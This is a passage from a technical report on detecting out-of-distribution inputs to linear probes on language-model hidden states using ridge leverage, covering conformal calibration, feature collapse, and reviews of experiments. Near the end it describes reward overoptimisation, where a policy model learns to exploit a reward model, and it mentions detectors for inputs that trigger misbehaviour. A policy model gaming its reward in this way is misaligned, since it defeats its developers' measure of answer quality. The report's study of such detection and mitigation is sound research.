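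Scoring the reconstruction errors by Mahalanobis distance gave an average AUROC of 0.860, against 0.816 for their squared length. This is close to comparing a small λ with a very large one, since leverage approaches squared length divided by λ as λ grows. But the autoencoder has already removed much of the strong variation from these errors, so the result doesn't show that weak directions are equally informative in raw hidden states. Normalising the features, which flattens their spread, made this detector worse but improved the standard ones.

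Janiak and colleagues recomputed the Mahalanobis score on the features themselves, using only the strongest or only the weakest directions. For one model, most of the detection ability came from weak directions. Some other models reached their best results with just a few strong directions, and others needed most of the directions. For language models, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* reports that the clearest anomalies were in the dimensions that vary least on clean inputs. But these anomalies were changes between layers caused by inputs that trigger misbehaviour, and ordinary changes of topic or format might appear in other dimensions. Zöngür and colleagues found that near-OOD images stand out in the directions that most affect a classifier's output, which is another reason not to assume that weak directions are always best.

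The analyst can try several values of λ on held-out familiar states and a few varied OOD collections, such as code, another language and unusually long texts. Expressing λ as a multiple of the average eigenvalue of G makes the values comparable between layers. A λ that works on only one OOD collection may be tuned to that kind of shift.

When no OOD examples are available, Fadnavis suggests computing leverage with λ and with 2λ, then increasing λ if the ranking changes substantially. This check guards against unstable scores, but it can't show that the detector works. A very large λ always passes, because the ranking approaches a ranking by squared length. If the chosen λ differs from the probe's, the leverage is still a valid detection score but is no longer proportional to the probe's epistemic variance.

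### Factorising and scoring

Computing the inverse of G + λI explicitly is unnecessary. A Cholesky factorisation writes the matrix as LL^T, where L has zeros above its diagonal. To score a centred state h, the computer solves Lz = h from the top row down, and then, apart from the constant 1/n,

ℓ(h) = ‖z‖².

For d = 4,096, the Cholesky factorisation takes about 11 billion multiplications and is done only once. Each score then takes about 8.4 million, half as many as with an explicit inverse. An eigendecomposition takes several times more computation than a Cholesky factorisation, but once the squared component of h along each eigenvector is known, rescoring h with a new λ takes only 4,096 additions and divisions. The eigendecomposition is therefore convenient for choosing λ. Once λ is fixed, a Cholesky factor is enough for deployment.

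For the n by n version, Fadnavis's paper and his blog post, *Leverage in High Dimensions*, both incorrectly give k^T (K + λI)^-1 k as the kernel leverage of a new point. The leverage is ‖h‖² minus this quantity, all divided by λ. In the earlier three-dimensional example with λ = 1, the published formula gives 35.03 for state a, whose leverage is 0.97, and 0 for state c, which no training state resembled. A detector that flags high values of this formula would therefore accept states unlike the training states, which it should flag.

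### Why the threshold needs held-out states

Training states score lower than new states from the same source, as the leave-one-out correction showed. For example, with no ridge penalty and n = 8,192 training states drawn from a zero-mean Gaussian in d = 4,096 dimensions, the average leverage is d/n = 0.5 for training states and d/(n − d − 1), or about 1.0, for new states.

In practice, the scores of training states and new states don't overlap. The standard deviation is about 0.008 for training states and 0.03 for new ones, so nearly all training states score between 0.47 and 0.53 and nearly all new ones between 0.9 and 1.1. A threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores would be about 0.52, so the detector would flag every new input, even those similar to the training data. A ridge penalty narrows the gap but generally doesn't close it.

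When the number of training states n is smaller than the hidden dimension d and the ridge penalty λ is small, the score of a new state h is roughly its squared distance from the span of the training states, divided by λ. Halving λ nearly doubles every new score, so the analyst needs to compare new scores with held-out scores to interpret them.

The analyst should therefore set some familiar inputs aside before computing the mean, the scales and G. If data are too scarce for this, the leave-one-out formula ℓ/(1 − ℓ) gives a good approximation of the held-out leverage, and in the Gaussian example it correctly turns 0.5 into 1.0. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on in-distribution validation data. Fadnavis recommends flagging inputs above the 99th percentile of held-out leverages, but did not test this on OOD detection.

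### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses the comparison with held-out states to guarantee a false-alarm rate, provided that the held-out states and the new familiar state are exchangeable. This means that shuffling their order wouldn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable.

Suppose there are m held-out scores. Under exchangeability, and if there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 possible ranks among them. For a false-alarm rate of at most α, the detector flags a state when its score exceeds the held-out score with rank

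⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉,

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 held-out states and α = 0.05, this is the 190th smallest score. A new familiar state exceeds it only if its rank is between 191 and 200, which has a probability of 10/200, or exactly 5%. At least 19 held-out states are necessary for a 5% rate and 99 for a 1% rate. With fewer, the formula asks for a rank above m, and the detector can never flag anything.

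The proof does not require the states to be Gaussian or G to be of any particular quality. It would hold even if the score were a random number, so a correct false-alarm rate does not show how many OOD inputs the detector catches. The held-out states also must not be used to choose λ or the layer. When such choices depend on data, Fadnavis recommends splitting the data into one part for fitting, one for comparing options and one for setting the threshold.

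The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible held-out samples, and the rate for any one sample can differ. The true rate usually lies between about 2% and 8% with 199 held-out states, and between 4% and 6% with 1,999.

Some kinds of familiar input, such as long texts or texts in a less common language, consistently score higher than others. A single threshold would concentrate the false alarms on them. Fadnavis describes Mondrian conformal prediction, which calibrates a separate threshold for each group. This gives every group the intended false-alarm rate, but it requires enough held-out examples from each one.

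### Tokens from one document

Tokens from the same document share a topic, a style and much of their context, so they aren't exchangeable with tokens from a new document. Suppose an analyst calibrates on 10,000 tokens from 20 documents of equal length, and all the tokens in a document have nearly the same score. The threshold then depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring document. With effectively only 20 independent observations, the true false-alarm rate could easily be near 0% or above 10%. A false alarm would also affect nearly every token in its document.

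Splitting a document's tokens between G and the held-out set is also a problem, because the held-out tokens will have unusually low leverage. The threshold will then be too low, and the detector will raise too many flags on new documents from the same source.

The solution is to calibrate on whole documents, with all of a document's tokens either in G or in the held-out set. The analyst then gives each held-out document a single score, such as its last-token leverage or its maximum token leverage, and ranks these scores. If the documents are exchangeable, the guarantee applies to each new document, however its tokens depend on each other. For the same reason, larger groups, such as several conversations with one user or several essays on one prompt, should stay together if deployment will bring new users or prompts.

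Calibrating by document also avoids relying on a per-token false-alarm rate, which can be misleading. If each token has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a document of only 100 independent tokens has a 63% chance of at least one.

### Using leverage to set interval widths

An analyst can use leverage to widen the probe's error bar instead of flagging the state. Ordinary split conformal prediction computes the absolute errors |y − w^T h| on held-out examples, picks the error q at the rank that gives the desired coverage, and reports every new prediction as w^T h ± q. The intervals all have the same width, although predictions at high leverage tend to be less accurate.

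Fadnavis divides each held-out error by √(1 + ℓ) before finding q, and then reports

w^T h ± q √(1 + ℓ(h)).

The square root comes from the predictive variance σ²(1 + ℓ). A state with leverage 4 gets an interval 2.2 times as wide as one with leverage 0. If the chosen level is 90%, the intervals contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average, because the same ranking argument applies to the divided errors.

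In simulations with 300 training examples and 30 variables, both methods reached 90% coverage overall. The weighting is meant to make coverage similar at low and high leverage. When the noise was constant, it reduced the gap in coverage from 4.5 percentage points to 0.1 in the main experiment, which used 200 repetitions, but only from 3.9 to 3.5 points in a smaller experiment with 20 repetitions.

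The effect was also small on real data. The gap went from 6.1 to 5.6 points on records of diabetes patients, from 18.9 to 18.8 on computer activity, and from 12.0 to 12.2 on superconductors. Adding a small model of how the noise varies reduced the last two gaps to 7.5 and 2.1 points but raised the first to 6.7. This suggests the uneven errors in the last two datasets came mostly from noise that leverage doesn't measure.

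With ridge leverage, the method also works when there are more variables than examples. With 300 examples, 300 variables and λ = 1, the weighting reduced the gap from 10.3 to 3.0 points. With 3,000 variables, it made almost no difference (2.3 against 2.1) because the leverages were nearly equal. In another test, with 100 examples and 200 variables, the weighting did slightly worse than constant widths at all five values of λ between 0.01 and 100. Overall coverage stayed close to 90% in the ridge tests that reported it.

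Fadnavis extends the method to neural networks by computing leverage from the last hidden layer. In ten repetitions with a small network on simulated nonlinear data, the gap fell from 5.1 to 2.9 points. He did not test language models.

For a probe on hidden states, interval widths might hardly vary among familiar inputs. In the Gaussian example with 8,192 states, new leverages between 0.9 and 1.1 give widths that differ by about 5%. An OOD input with much higher leverage would get a visibly wider interval, but the coverage guarantee wouldn't apply because the input isn't exchangeable with the held-out examples. Fadnavis describes the extra width under distribution shift as a heuristic and advises flagging high-leverage inputs even when the method reports intervals.

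## When do the scores mislead?

A calibrated threshold controls how often a leverage detector flags familiar inputs, but it doesn't ensure that low-leverage predictions are right or that high-leverage predictions are wrong. Low leverage is falsely reassuring when the network maps an unfamiliar input onto a familiar state, when unfamiliar states have unusually small norms, or when the relation between states and labels has changed. High leverage is a false alarm when a state is unusual only in ways that don't matter for the label.

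### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps an unfamiliar input, such as a page of code, to the same hidden state h as a familiar one. Every score that depends only on h, including a density model's, is then the same for both inputs. Adding training states or choosing a better ridge penalty λ can't fix this, because h no longer contains the difference between the inputs.

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with a network that separates two clusters of points in a plane. When they passed a grid of unrelated points through it, the network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, placing a point from an unrelated area on top of one of the classes. One number is enough to tell two clusters apart, so training did not require the network to keep a second.

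Mahalanobis distance can also fail to detect new kinds of objects in photographs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, with 95% accuracy. They then used Mahalanobis distance on its features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats.

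Some training methods encourage collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues studied deep kernel learning, which trains a network together with a Gaussian process on its features. Once the model fits the labels well, the main part of the objective left to reduce is log |K + σ²I|, where K contains the kernel values between training inputs. For two training states of length 1, a linear kernel and σ² = 0.01, this term is 0.02 if the states are at right angles and −3.9 if they coincide, so training can improve the objective just by moving them together. The marginal likelihood that Fiedler and Lucia use to train the layers below a Bayesian last layer contains a determinant of the same form, so it probably encourages collapse too. Fitting a probe on a frozen network doesn't, because it leaves the features unchanged.

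Exact collapse, where different inputs get the same hidden state, seems unlikely in language models. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes their hidden states as a "functionally lossless copy of the user's input". But a detector can still miss an unfamiliar input if its hidden state differs from familiar ones by only a small amount compared with the spread of the training data. For example, if 10,000 training states have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and code differs from familiar questions only by 0.1 in that direction, the difference adds about 0.000001 to the leverage.

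To estimate how much information the features had lost, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on familiar and OOD features together. Even for the largest image model they tried, its AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult OOD dataset. They treat this shortfall as an error that no feature-based detector can avoid, but a linear classifier can't establish that. If unfamiliar states surround the familiar ones evenly, no linear classifier does better than chance, but leverage can separate the two groups because it squares each component.

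It is less clear whether tight clusters of familiar states are harmful in themselves. Late in a classifier's training, the features of each class tend to shrink towards a single point, which researchers call neural collapse. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that a penalty pulling each class together made OOD detection worse. But it also cites a 2022 study by Haas and colleagues as evidence that a method that causes early neural collapse improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites the same study as evidence that features close to neural collapse harm detection. In principle, tight clusters leave more directions empty, which should make leverage more sensitive, but detection suffers when unfamiliar inputs also land on the clusters.

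*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) suggests a practical test: withholding part of the training data and checking that the withheld part doesn't collapse. For a probe, the analyst could leave one topic out of G and see whether its states score higher than held-out states from the other topics. If they don't, the detector will probably miss similar material in use. Passing is weaker evidence, since the test covers only the withheld topic.

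### Distance-preserving training

The usual remedy is to train the network so that its features roughly preserve distances between inputs. Formally, for some constants 0 < a ≤ b and any two inputs x and x′,

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖.

The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps in h.

Spectral normalisation, the most common way to pursue this, rescales each weight matrix during training so that it can't stretch any vector by more than a chosen factor c. This gives only the upper bound. The lower bound also needs residual connections, which add a layer's input to its result, so that the layer outputs x + g(x). If g changes by at most c times the change in its input, the outputs for x and x′ are at least (1 − c)‖x − x′‖ apart. With c = 0.5, each layer preserves at least half of every distance. Over ten layers,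 the guaranteed minimum falls to about a thousandth of the original distance, so the case for the method rests more on experiments than on the bound.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues used this method in a model that ran only 3% slower than an ordinary classifier. Its AUROC on one standard image test was 0.958, against 0.876 for a similar model without the constraint, though the two models also used different network architectures. The researchers describe drawbacks of two alternatives. A penalty on the network's gradients encourages the constraint without guaranteeing it and can make training unstable, while reversible layers can guarantee both bounds but need much more memory and are hard to train.

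The main drawback for a probe on an existing language model is that spectral normalisation requires retraining the model. The method also needs a distance between inputs that reflects how different they are. D'Angelo and Henning found that distance between pixels often doesn't, and text has a similar problem, since adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Researchers still use spectral normalisation when they train the whole network themselves, as in the regression models of *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026).

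### Shrinking hidden states

Without an intercept, halving a state quarters its leverage. In the earlier three-dimensional example with λ = 1, shrinking the state (0, 0, 2) to (0, 0, 0.6) lowers its leverage from 4 to 0.36. The shrunken state then has lower leverage than every training state, each of which has 0.44, even though the training data still don't cover its direction.

The scores can mislead because unfamiliar inputs sometimes produce short hidden states. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, then tested them on rotated or noisy versions. In the later layers, the average squared length of the features fell as the shift grew. They argue that a layer's weight matrix W responds strongly to a few directions, where most of the familiar features lie, and weakly to the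 rest. Unfamiliar features lie more in the weak directions, so multiplying by W shrinks them.

Whether leverage detects such an input can therefore depend on which side of W the analyst measures it. Suppose 100 familiar features have coordinates ±1 and ±0.1, with the signs evenly mixed, and an unfamiliar feature is (0.5, 0.85), which has almost the same length. W keeps the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.1. The scores with λ = 1 are:

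| | Familiar state | Unfamiliar state |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage before W | 0.015 | 0.364 |
| Leverage after W | 0.0100 | 0.0096 |

Before W multiplies the states, the unfamiliar state scores 24 times as high as a familiar one. Afterwards it scores slightly lower than the familiar one, because the penalty now far outweighs the small second coordinate. A much smaller λ would restore the difference, since unpenalised leverage does not change when an invertible matrix multiplies every state.

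*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a detector based on a similar pattern. It computes the share of a state's length lying along the main directions of the familiar features, on the premise that this share is small for OOD inputs. If the rest of the length is still present at the chosen layer, leverage with a small λ should also detect these inputs.

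When features shrink, the biases in the remaining layers dominate the network's output. Kang and colleagues found across eight datasets that predictions drifted towards a constant, often close to the best guess possible without the input. But if a separately fitted probe's intercept makes it predict the average label at the training mean m, then at h = 0 it predicts the average label minus w^T m, which could be far from any sensible guess.

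Unfamiliar states need not have small norms. Kang and colleagues themselves found that predictions did not revert to the constant on adversarial inputs. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that ReLU networks approach linear functions along any direction from the origin, so their outputs can keep growing as the input gets further away.

For language models, the closest recent evidence concerns the sparsity of hidden states rather than their length. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a hidden state's squared length comes from its largest activations, such as the top 10%. This share rose with the difficulty of mathematical problems, the number of answer choices and the length of the context, and when the context contradicted what the model had learned. But the share is a ratio that stays the same if every activation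 is halved, so the result doesn't show whether the states get shorter or longer.

Sparsity can raise or lower leverage. For example, suppose a state of length 1 has two uncorrelated activations whose entries in G are 10,000 and 100, and the penalty is negligible. If both activations contribute equally to the state's squared length, its leverage is 0.0051. Leverage falls to 0.0011 if the first activation contributes 90% of the squared length, and rises to 0.0090 if the second does. The effect Jin and colleagues found was also noisy for individual inputs and much clearer in the final layer than in the middle ones, where the states barely changed with context length. A detector that scores single inputs at a middle layer would probably pick up little of it.

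For some scores, it is uncertain whether high or low values indicate out-of-distribution input. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) adapts a method that averages the spread of a text's token states and their drift between layers, and treats low values as suspicious. Leverage treats large deviations as suspicious. Each score therefore assumes a direction, which the analyst should test on known examples.

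Centring the states usually prevents a short state from getting the lowest score, as long as the training mean is far from the origin. Dividing every state by its length also removes the problem, but it can discard useful information. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), full normalisation severely degraded a curvature-based detector, while partial normalisation improved it.

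### Changed labels

Covariate shift changes which kinds of input arrive, but not the distribution of labels for a given input. Concept shift changes that distribution. Leverage uses no labels from the new source, so it can't detect concept shift.

If an exam board raises its standards so that essays it used to place at level 4 now get a 3, the essays' hidden states and leverage stay the same, but the probe's predictions are now a level too high. Conformal calibration doesn't help, because the new hidden states are exchangeable with the held-out ones, so the detector flags them at the usual rate. A threshold calibrated on ordinary inputs also guarantees nothing about inputs chosen to avoid being flagged.

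Feature collapse can also produce concept shift in the hidden states. If code and English questions produce the same states but differ in difficulty, the right label for a given h depends on which kind of text produced it, even though the label for each text is fixed.

Detecting concept shift takes new labels, though perhaps only a few. If the probe's errors normally have a standard deviation of one level, the average error over 25 newly graded essays has a standard error of 0.2 levels, so a change of a full level in the average error would be obvious.

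### Which part of the error leverage measures

Let f(h) be the true average label at state h, let f be the list of these averages for the training states, and write A = G + λI as before. Keep the training states fixed and average over the noise in the labels. The expected squared error of a ridge probe on a new label at h is then

σ² + (f(h) − h^T A^-1 H^T f)² + σ² h^T A^-1 G A^-1 h.

These terms are the noise in the new label, the squared bias, and the variance of the prediction. Bias is the difference between the true average label and the probe's prediction averaged over many draws of the training noise.

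Without a ridge penalty, σ² ℓ(h) is exactly the prediction's variance. With a penalty, it also includes the squared bias from shrinking the weights, averaged over the Bayesian prior. Leverage doesn't measure the bias from fitting a linear model to a curved relationship, which can be large even where leverage is low, such as in a gap between clusters. It also doesn't measure bias from concept shift, which changes f(h) at the new state without changing the training labels, or account for noise that varies between inputs.

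Under favourable conditions, leverage predicts the whole avoidable error. Eyre, Creager and colleagues (2023), in *Out of the Ordinary*, analyse least squares without a penalty under covariate shift. They assume that the same linear relation holds in both datasets and that every new state lies in the span of the training states. Let g_i and u_i be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of G, and let t_j and v_j be those of the matching matrix for the new states. They prove that the expected total squared error on the new states, compared with noise-free labels, is

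σ² Σ_i Σ_j (t_j / g_i) (u_i^T v_j)².

Summing over j gives the ratio of the new states' total squared component along u_i to that of the training states. The whole expression therefore equals σ² times the sum of the new states' leverages.

Most of this error comes from directions in which the training states vary little and the new states vary a lot. Eyre and colleagues call this spectral inflation. On a poverty-mapping dataset, they found much more of it in a network's features for an OOD sample than for an in-distribution one. Their assumptions exclude concept shift, curved relationships and states like (0, 0, 2) that lie outside the span, so on real data average leverage times σ² estimates only one part of the error.

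### Unusual in ways that don't matter

In the first example of this report, the training states were (±1, 0) and (±2, 0), and the probe predicted 0.91 for the state (1, 50). With λ = 1, that state has a leverage of 2,500, which flags it as out-of-distribution. If the label depends only on the first coordinate, 0.91 is close to the correct value of 1 and the flag is a false alarm. If the second coordinate matters, the error could be very large. The training data contain no evidence either way, so the flag was reasonable even if the prediction is right.

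Ignoring directions in which the probe has no weight would mostly hide states like (1, 50), about which the probe has no information. A weight can be near zero because the training states varied in that direction but the labels didn't depend on it. In that case, g_j is large and leverage already counts the direction lightly. A weight can also be near zero because the training states never varied in that direction, so the penalty set the weight to zero.

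Eyre and colleagues use unlabelled data from the new source to remove some directions from a fitted regression. Suppose the training states have a total squared component of 100 in some direction and the new states have 10,000. Keeping the estimated weight there gives an expected total squared error of 100σ². Setting it to zero gives an error of 10,000 times the square of the true weight. Removing the direction is therefore better when the true weight is smaller than 0.1σ in magnitude, and if the true weight is zero, the error from that direction disappears. Leverage computed from the original G is still as high, so a detector would raise false alarms about a direction that the repaired probe no longer uses.

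### What predicts whether a probe transfers

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, studied transfer directly in language models. They compared an existing probe w with a reference probe v, trained on the new dataset, by computing

w^T C v / √((w^T C w)(v^T C v)),

where C is the covariance of the new hidden states. This is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the new data. An ordinary cosine, which leaves out C, treats all directions alike, including those in which the new data hardly vary.

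Across 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, a linear fit on this correlation explained at least 93% of the variation in the existing probe's AUROC on new data. This held in every condition tested, including three models and several layers. A linear fit on the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%.

The relationship between the existing probe's AUROC and its correlation with the reference probe's outputs is nearly straight because both curves flatten at a similar rate as the classes separate. Let s be the gap between the two classes' average outputs from the existing probe, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the classes are equally common and the outputs are Gaussian, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. When the reference probe separates the classes very well, the correlation is close to s/√(4 + s²). As s goes from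 0 to 1 to 2, the AUROC goes from 0.50 to 0.76 to 0.92 and the correlation from 0 to 0.45 to 0.71. A straight line fit less well with a reference probe based on the difference of averages, and in simulations with unbalanced classes.

Leverage can disagree with this measure in both directions. Suppose the training states vary equally in two coordinates, and the label depends on the first coordinate in the training data but on the second in the new data. The new states have ordinary leverage, yet the outputs of probes trained on the old and new data are uncorrelated, and the old probe has an AUROC of 0.5 on the new data. Suppose instead that the label depends on the first coordinate in both datasets, but all the new states are shifted far along an irrelevant third coordinate. Their leverage is very high, but the old probe still ranks them correctly.

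The correlation can't replace leverage as a detector, though, because it describes a whole dataset instead of a single input. Training the reference probe also requires labels from the new source, and anyone with those labels could measure the old probe's AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues suggest that probes trained without labels might serve as the reference, but they leave that to future work.

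### Is leverage answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that most OOD detectors are flawed in principle because they don't test whether an input came from a different distribution. Feature-based detectors test whether the input's features are far from the training features, and uncertainty-based detectors test whether the model is unsure of the label. As in the dogs and cats example, an OOD input can have ordinary features, and a familiar input can be ambiguous. Li and colleagues focus on classifiers trained only on familiar classes, but their argument also covers Mahalanobis distance and Bayesian last layers, and therefore leverage.

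They argue that nobody can choose the best distance without knowing the OOD data. On four image classifiers, they kept only the principal components that best separated a particular OOD dataset from the in-distribution data. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the components that worked best for one OOD dataset made others harder to detect. The best λ for ridge leverage also depends on the OOD data.

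They also object that density alone doesn't determine whether an input is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the probability that h is OOD depends on the ratio of its density under the OOD distribution to its density under the familiar one. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, likewise argue that such a ratio is the principled test. Suppose familiar states follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD states have mean 2 and the same variance. The ratio increases with h, so the best detector flags large positive values and has an AUROC of 0.92. Leverage ranks states by h² and reaches 0.86. If the OOD mean were −2 instead, the first detector's AUROC would fall to 0.08, while leverage's would stay at 0.86. Leverage is less accurate than the best detector for either shift because it scores positive and negative values alike.

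Epistemic uncertainty can become less useful for detection as familiar data accumulate, which is a serious problem for detectors that use the averaged class probability but not for a ranking by leverage. In an experiment with a Bayesian last layer, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse with more training data and approached that of an ordinary classifier. To see why leverage is different, suppose familiar states have variance 1 in each of ten directions and a new state lies ten units out along one of them. With 1,000 training states and a negligible penalty, average familiar leverage is about 0.01 and the new state's is 0.1. With a million, both are a thousand times smaller, but their ratio is the same. The threshold needs recalibrating, but the AUROC doesn't change. The error bar does become less useful, because at the new state it narrows from 1.05σ to almost exactly σ even though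 there are still no data there.

One response to the critique is to use examples from outside the familiar distribution. *SCOPED* (2025) describes an image detector that can use a broad outside dataset as well as the familiar data. Such examples help most when they resemble what arrives later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "unseen" class. The classifier correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class but struggled with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

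Leverage is best defended as a narrower test of whether the fitting data determine the probe's prediction at h. The minimum formula from earlier in the report makes this precise. The test requires no assumption about where OOD inputs come from, so the fitting data are enough to carry it out.

An accidental experiment in Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, shows the difference between coverage and an OOD label. A benchmark of scanned documents designated memos as the OOD class, although memos were in the data used to train the network and fit the detectors. Mahalanobis distance on the network's embeddings had an AUROC of 0.555, and a Gaussian detector built on the network's responses to perturbations scored 0.326, well below chance. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the figures rose to 0.937 and 0.911. The detectors had been right that the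 fitting data covered memos, and the benchmark counted this as an error. (The paper is a preprint by a single author.)

Coverage doesn't guarantee correct predictions either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model that never learned to recognise one traffic sign, although the sign is within the range of conditions the model was built for. A linear probe can similarly fail on familiar inputs if the property it predicts isn't a linear function of h. More data from the same source would lower the leverage of those inputs without correcting the predictions.

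## What have experiments with predictive variance on network features found?

Researchers have tested scores closely related to ridge leverage on image classifiers, language models and reward models (networks that grade a language model's answers). These scores tend to rise where a model has little relevant data, and they sometimes match or beat methods that need much more computation. None of the studies below measured how well plain ridge leverage, computed on a language model's hidden states, separates familiar text from OOD text. The scores closest to ridge leverage were used for other purposes, and the one probe study that tested OOD detection used images.

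### Probes that separate ambiguity from missing data

A probe that returns a probability of 0.5 may have been trained on conflicting labels for similar inputs, or on no similar inputs at all. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) introduces a probe that distinguishes these cases. It places a Gaussian process over the log-odds of the label and uses it to compute separate measures of how ambiguous the label is and how far the data have narrowed down the probability.

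One example uses CoCa, a model trained on images and captions. Given one rabbit image labelled positive, the probe assigned a new rabbit image a 0.96 probability of being positive. Adding a dog labelled negative lowered this to 0.6, and adding another rabbit labelled negative lowered it to 0.37. The probe's confidence in its estimate grew with each example, even as the probability fell.

They also tested the probe on a small network trained on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images of coloured objects. They randomly relabelled half of the positive examples as negative, so the correct probability for a positive input was 0.5. With enough examples, the Gaussian process probe's estimates centred on 0.5 with high confidence. The comparison method refitted a logistic probe on 100 random resamples of the same examples. It gave extreme probabilities from eight examples onwards, and was more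 confident after two examples than after more. This fits the earlier argument that refitted probes can agree with one another where they have no data.

For OOD detection, Wang and colleagues use the posterior variance of the log-odds. They append a 1 to each activation vector and divide the result by its length, which gives a unit vector u. The log-odds are the difference between two random functions, and the variance is the sum of their variances:

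v u^T (I + Σ a_i u_i u_i^T)^-1 u + v u^T (I + Σ b_i u_i u_i^T)^-1 u.

Here v is each function's prior variance. With the settings from the probing experiments, v is 2.4, the weight a_i is 13.4 for positive examples and 1 for negative ones, and b_i is 1 for positive examples and 13.4 for negative ones. Each term is therefore a ridge leverage with λ = 1 and weighted training states.

Two things distinguish this score from plain ridge leverage. It depends almost entirely on a state's direction, because dividing by length removes the rest, and it also depends on the labels. The table gives the variance at a state after the probe has seen examples at exactly that state:

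| Labels seen at the state | Variance of the log-odds |
|---|---|
| None | 4.80 |
| One positive | 1.37 |
| Two positive | 0.89 |
| One positive, one negative | 0.31 |

Conflicting labels leave less variance in the predicted log-odds than matching labels do, because log-odds are hard to estimate when the probability is near 1. For instance, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 are almost the same prediction but differ by 2.3 in log-odds. Predictive variance can therefore rate a state deep inside one class as less familiar than a state where the classes mix. Plain leverage doesn't have this problem.

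Wang and colleagues used images of uniform random noise as the OOD inputs in all their tests. On the 3D Shapes network, they compared 1,024 noise images with 1,024 familiar images. They then tested probes on CoCa and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, for ten pairs of categories, such as dogs and snakes. Each of these tests compared 128 noise images with 128 new photographs from the two categories. The baselines were the linear probe's highest class probability, the variance across resampled probes, the distance to the nearest training states and Mahalanobis distance.

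Wang and colleagues plot the AUROC against the number of training examples but don't list values. They conclude that their score was on par with the best baseline in each task, though not always the best. Random noise is an extreme far-OOD input, so the test can't show whether the score would detect a new topic or even a new kind of photograph. The result for Mahalanobis distance is more informative for probes with few labels. Mahalanobis distance performed worse, possibly because its covariance matrix had no inverse, a problem that the Gaussian process's prior avoids in the same way as a ridge penalty.

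### Regressions between layers

Dakhmouche and colleagues tested whether Bayesian linear regression could detect wrong answers by four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each regression predicts an activation in one layer from the layer before. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

For every activation, they fitted two regressions to predict its change between the two layers, one on questions that the language model had answered correctly and one on questions that it had answered wrongly. For a new question, they computed the log ratio of the observed change's likelihoods under the two regressions. A logistic regression then used the 100 most informative of these ratios to predict whether the answer was correct.

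The table gives AUROCs for separating correct answers from wrong ones using the hidden state of the answer token. Every method below the first row also uses the model's probability for its answer.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for its answer | 0.809 | 0.650 | 0.791 | 0.743 |
| Raw activations | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.769 |
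| Ordinary regressions | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.794 | 0.772 |
| Bayesian regressions | 0.812 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.770 |

The Bayesian regressions clearly beat the model's own probability on Qwen3 and SmolLM3, but so did a logistic regression on the raw activations. The differences among the last three rows are within the variation between test folds. A plain Gaussian density for each activation did about as well.

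The ordinary regressions have no weight uncertainty, so their results indicate that the epistemic variance contributed nothing measurable. This variance was small because each regression used only 16 combinations of the previous layer's activations, while there were 99,842 training questions. Even if the language model had got only a tenth of them wrong, the average leverage in the regression for wrong answers would be about 17/10,000, or 0.002. With leverage ℓ this small, the predictive variance σ²(1 + ℓ) is almost exactly σ² for a typical question, and the likelihood depends almost entirely on the squared prediction error.

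The study's training and test questions were of the same kind, so few inputs would have had high leverage. Leverage might have been large enough to matter on a page of computer code, but the test included no such inputs, so the study doesn't show that leverage fails on language models.

### Leverage as a penalty on rewards

Research on reward models has used a score much closer to plain ridge leverage. A reward model is usually a language model with a linear layer on top that turns the last hidden state into a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, then use it to train a second language model, the policy, to write answers that get high rewards. If this training goes on too long, the policy learns to write answers whose rewards are too high, and the reward keeps rising while the real quality falls. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation.

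Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure the reward model's uncertainty about an answer by

U = b √(e^T M^-1 e), with M = λI + Σ e_i e_i^T.

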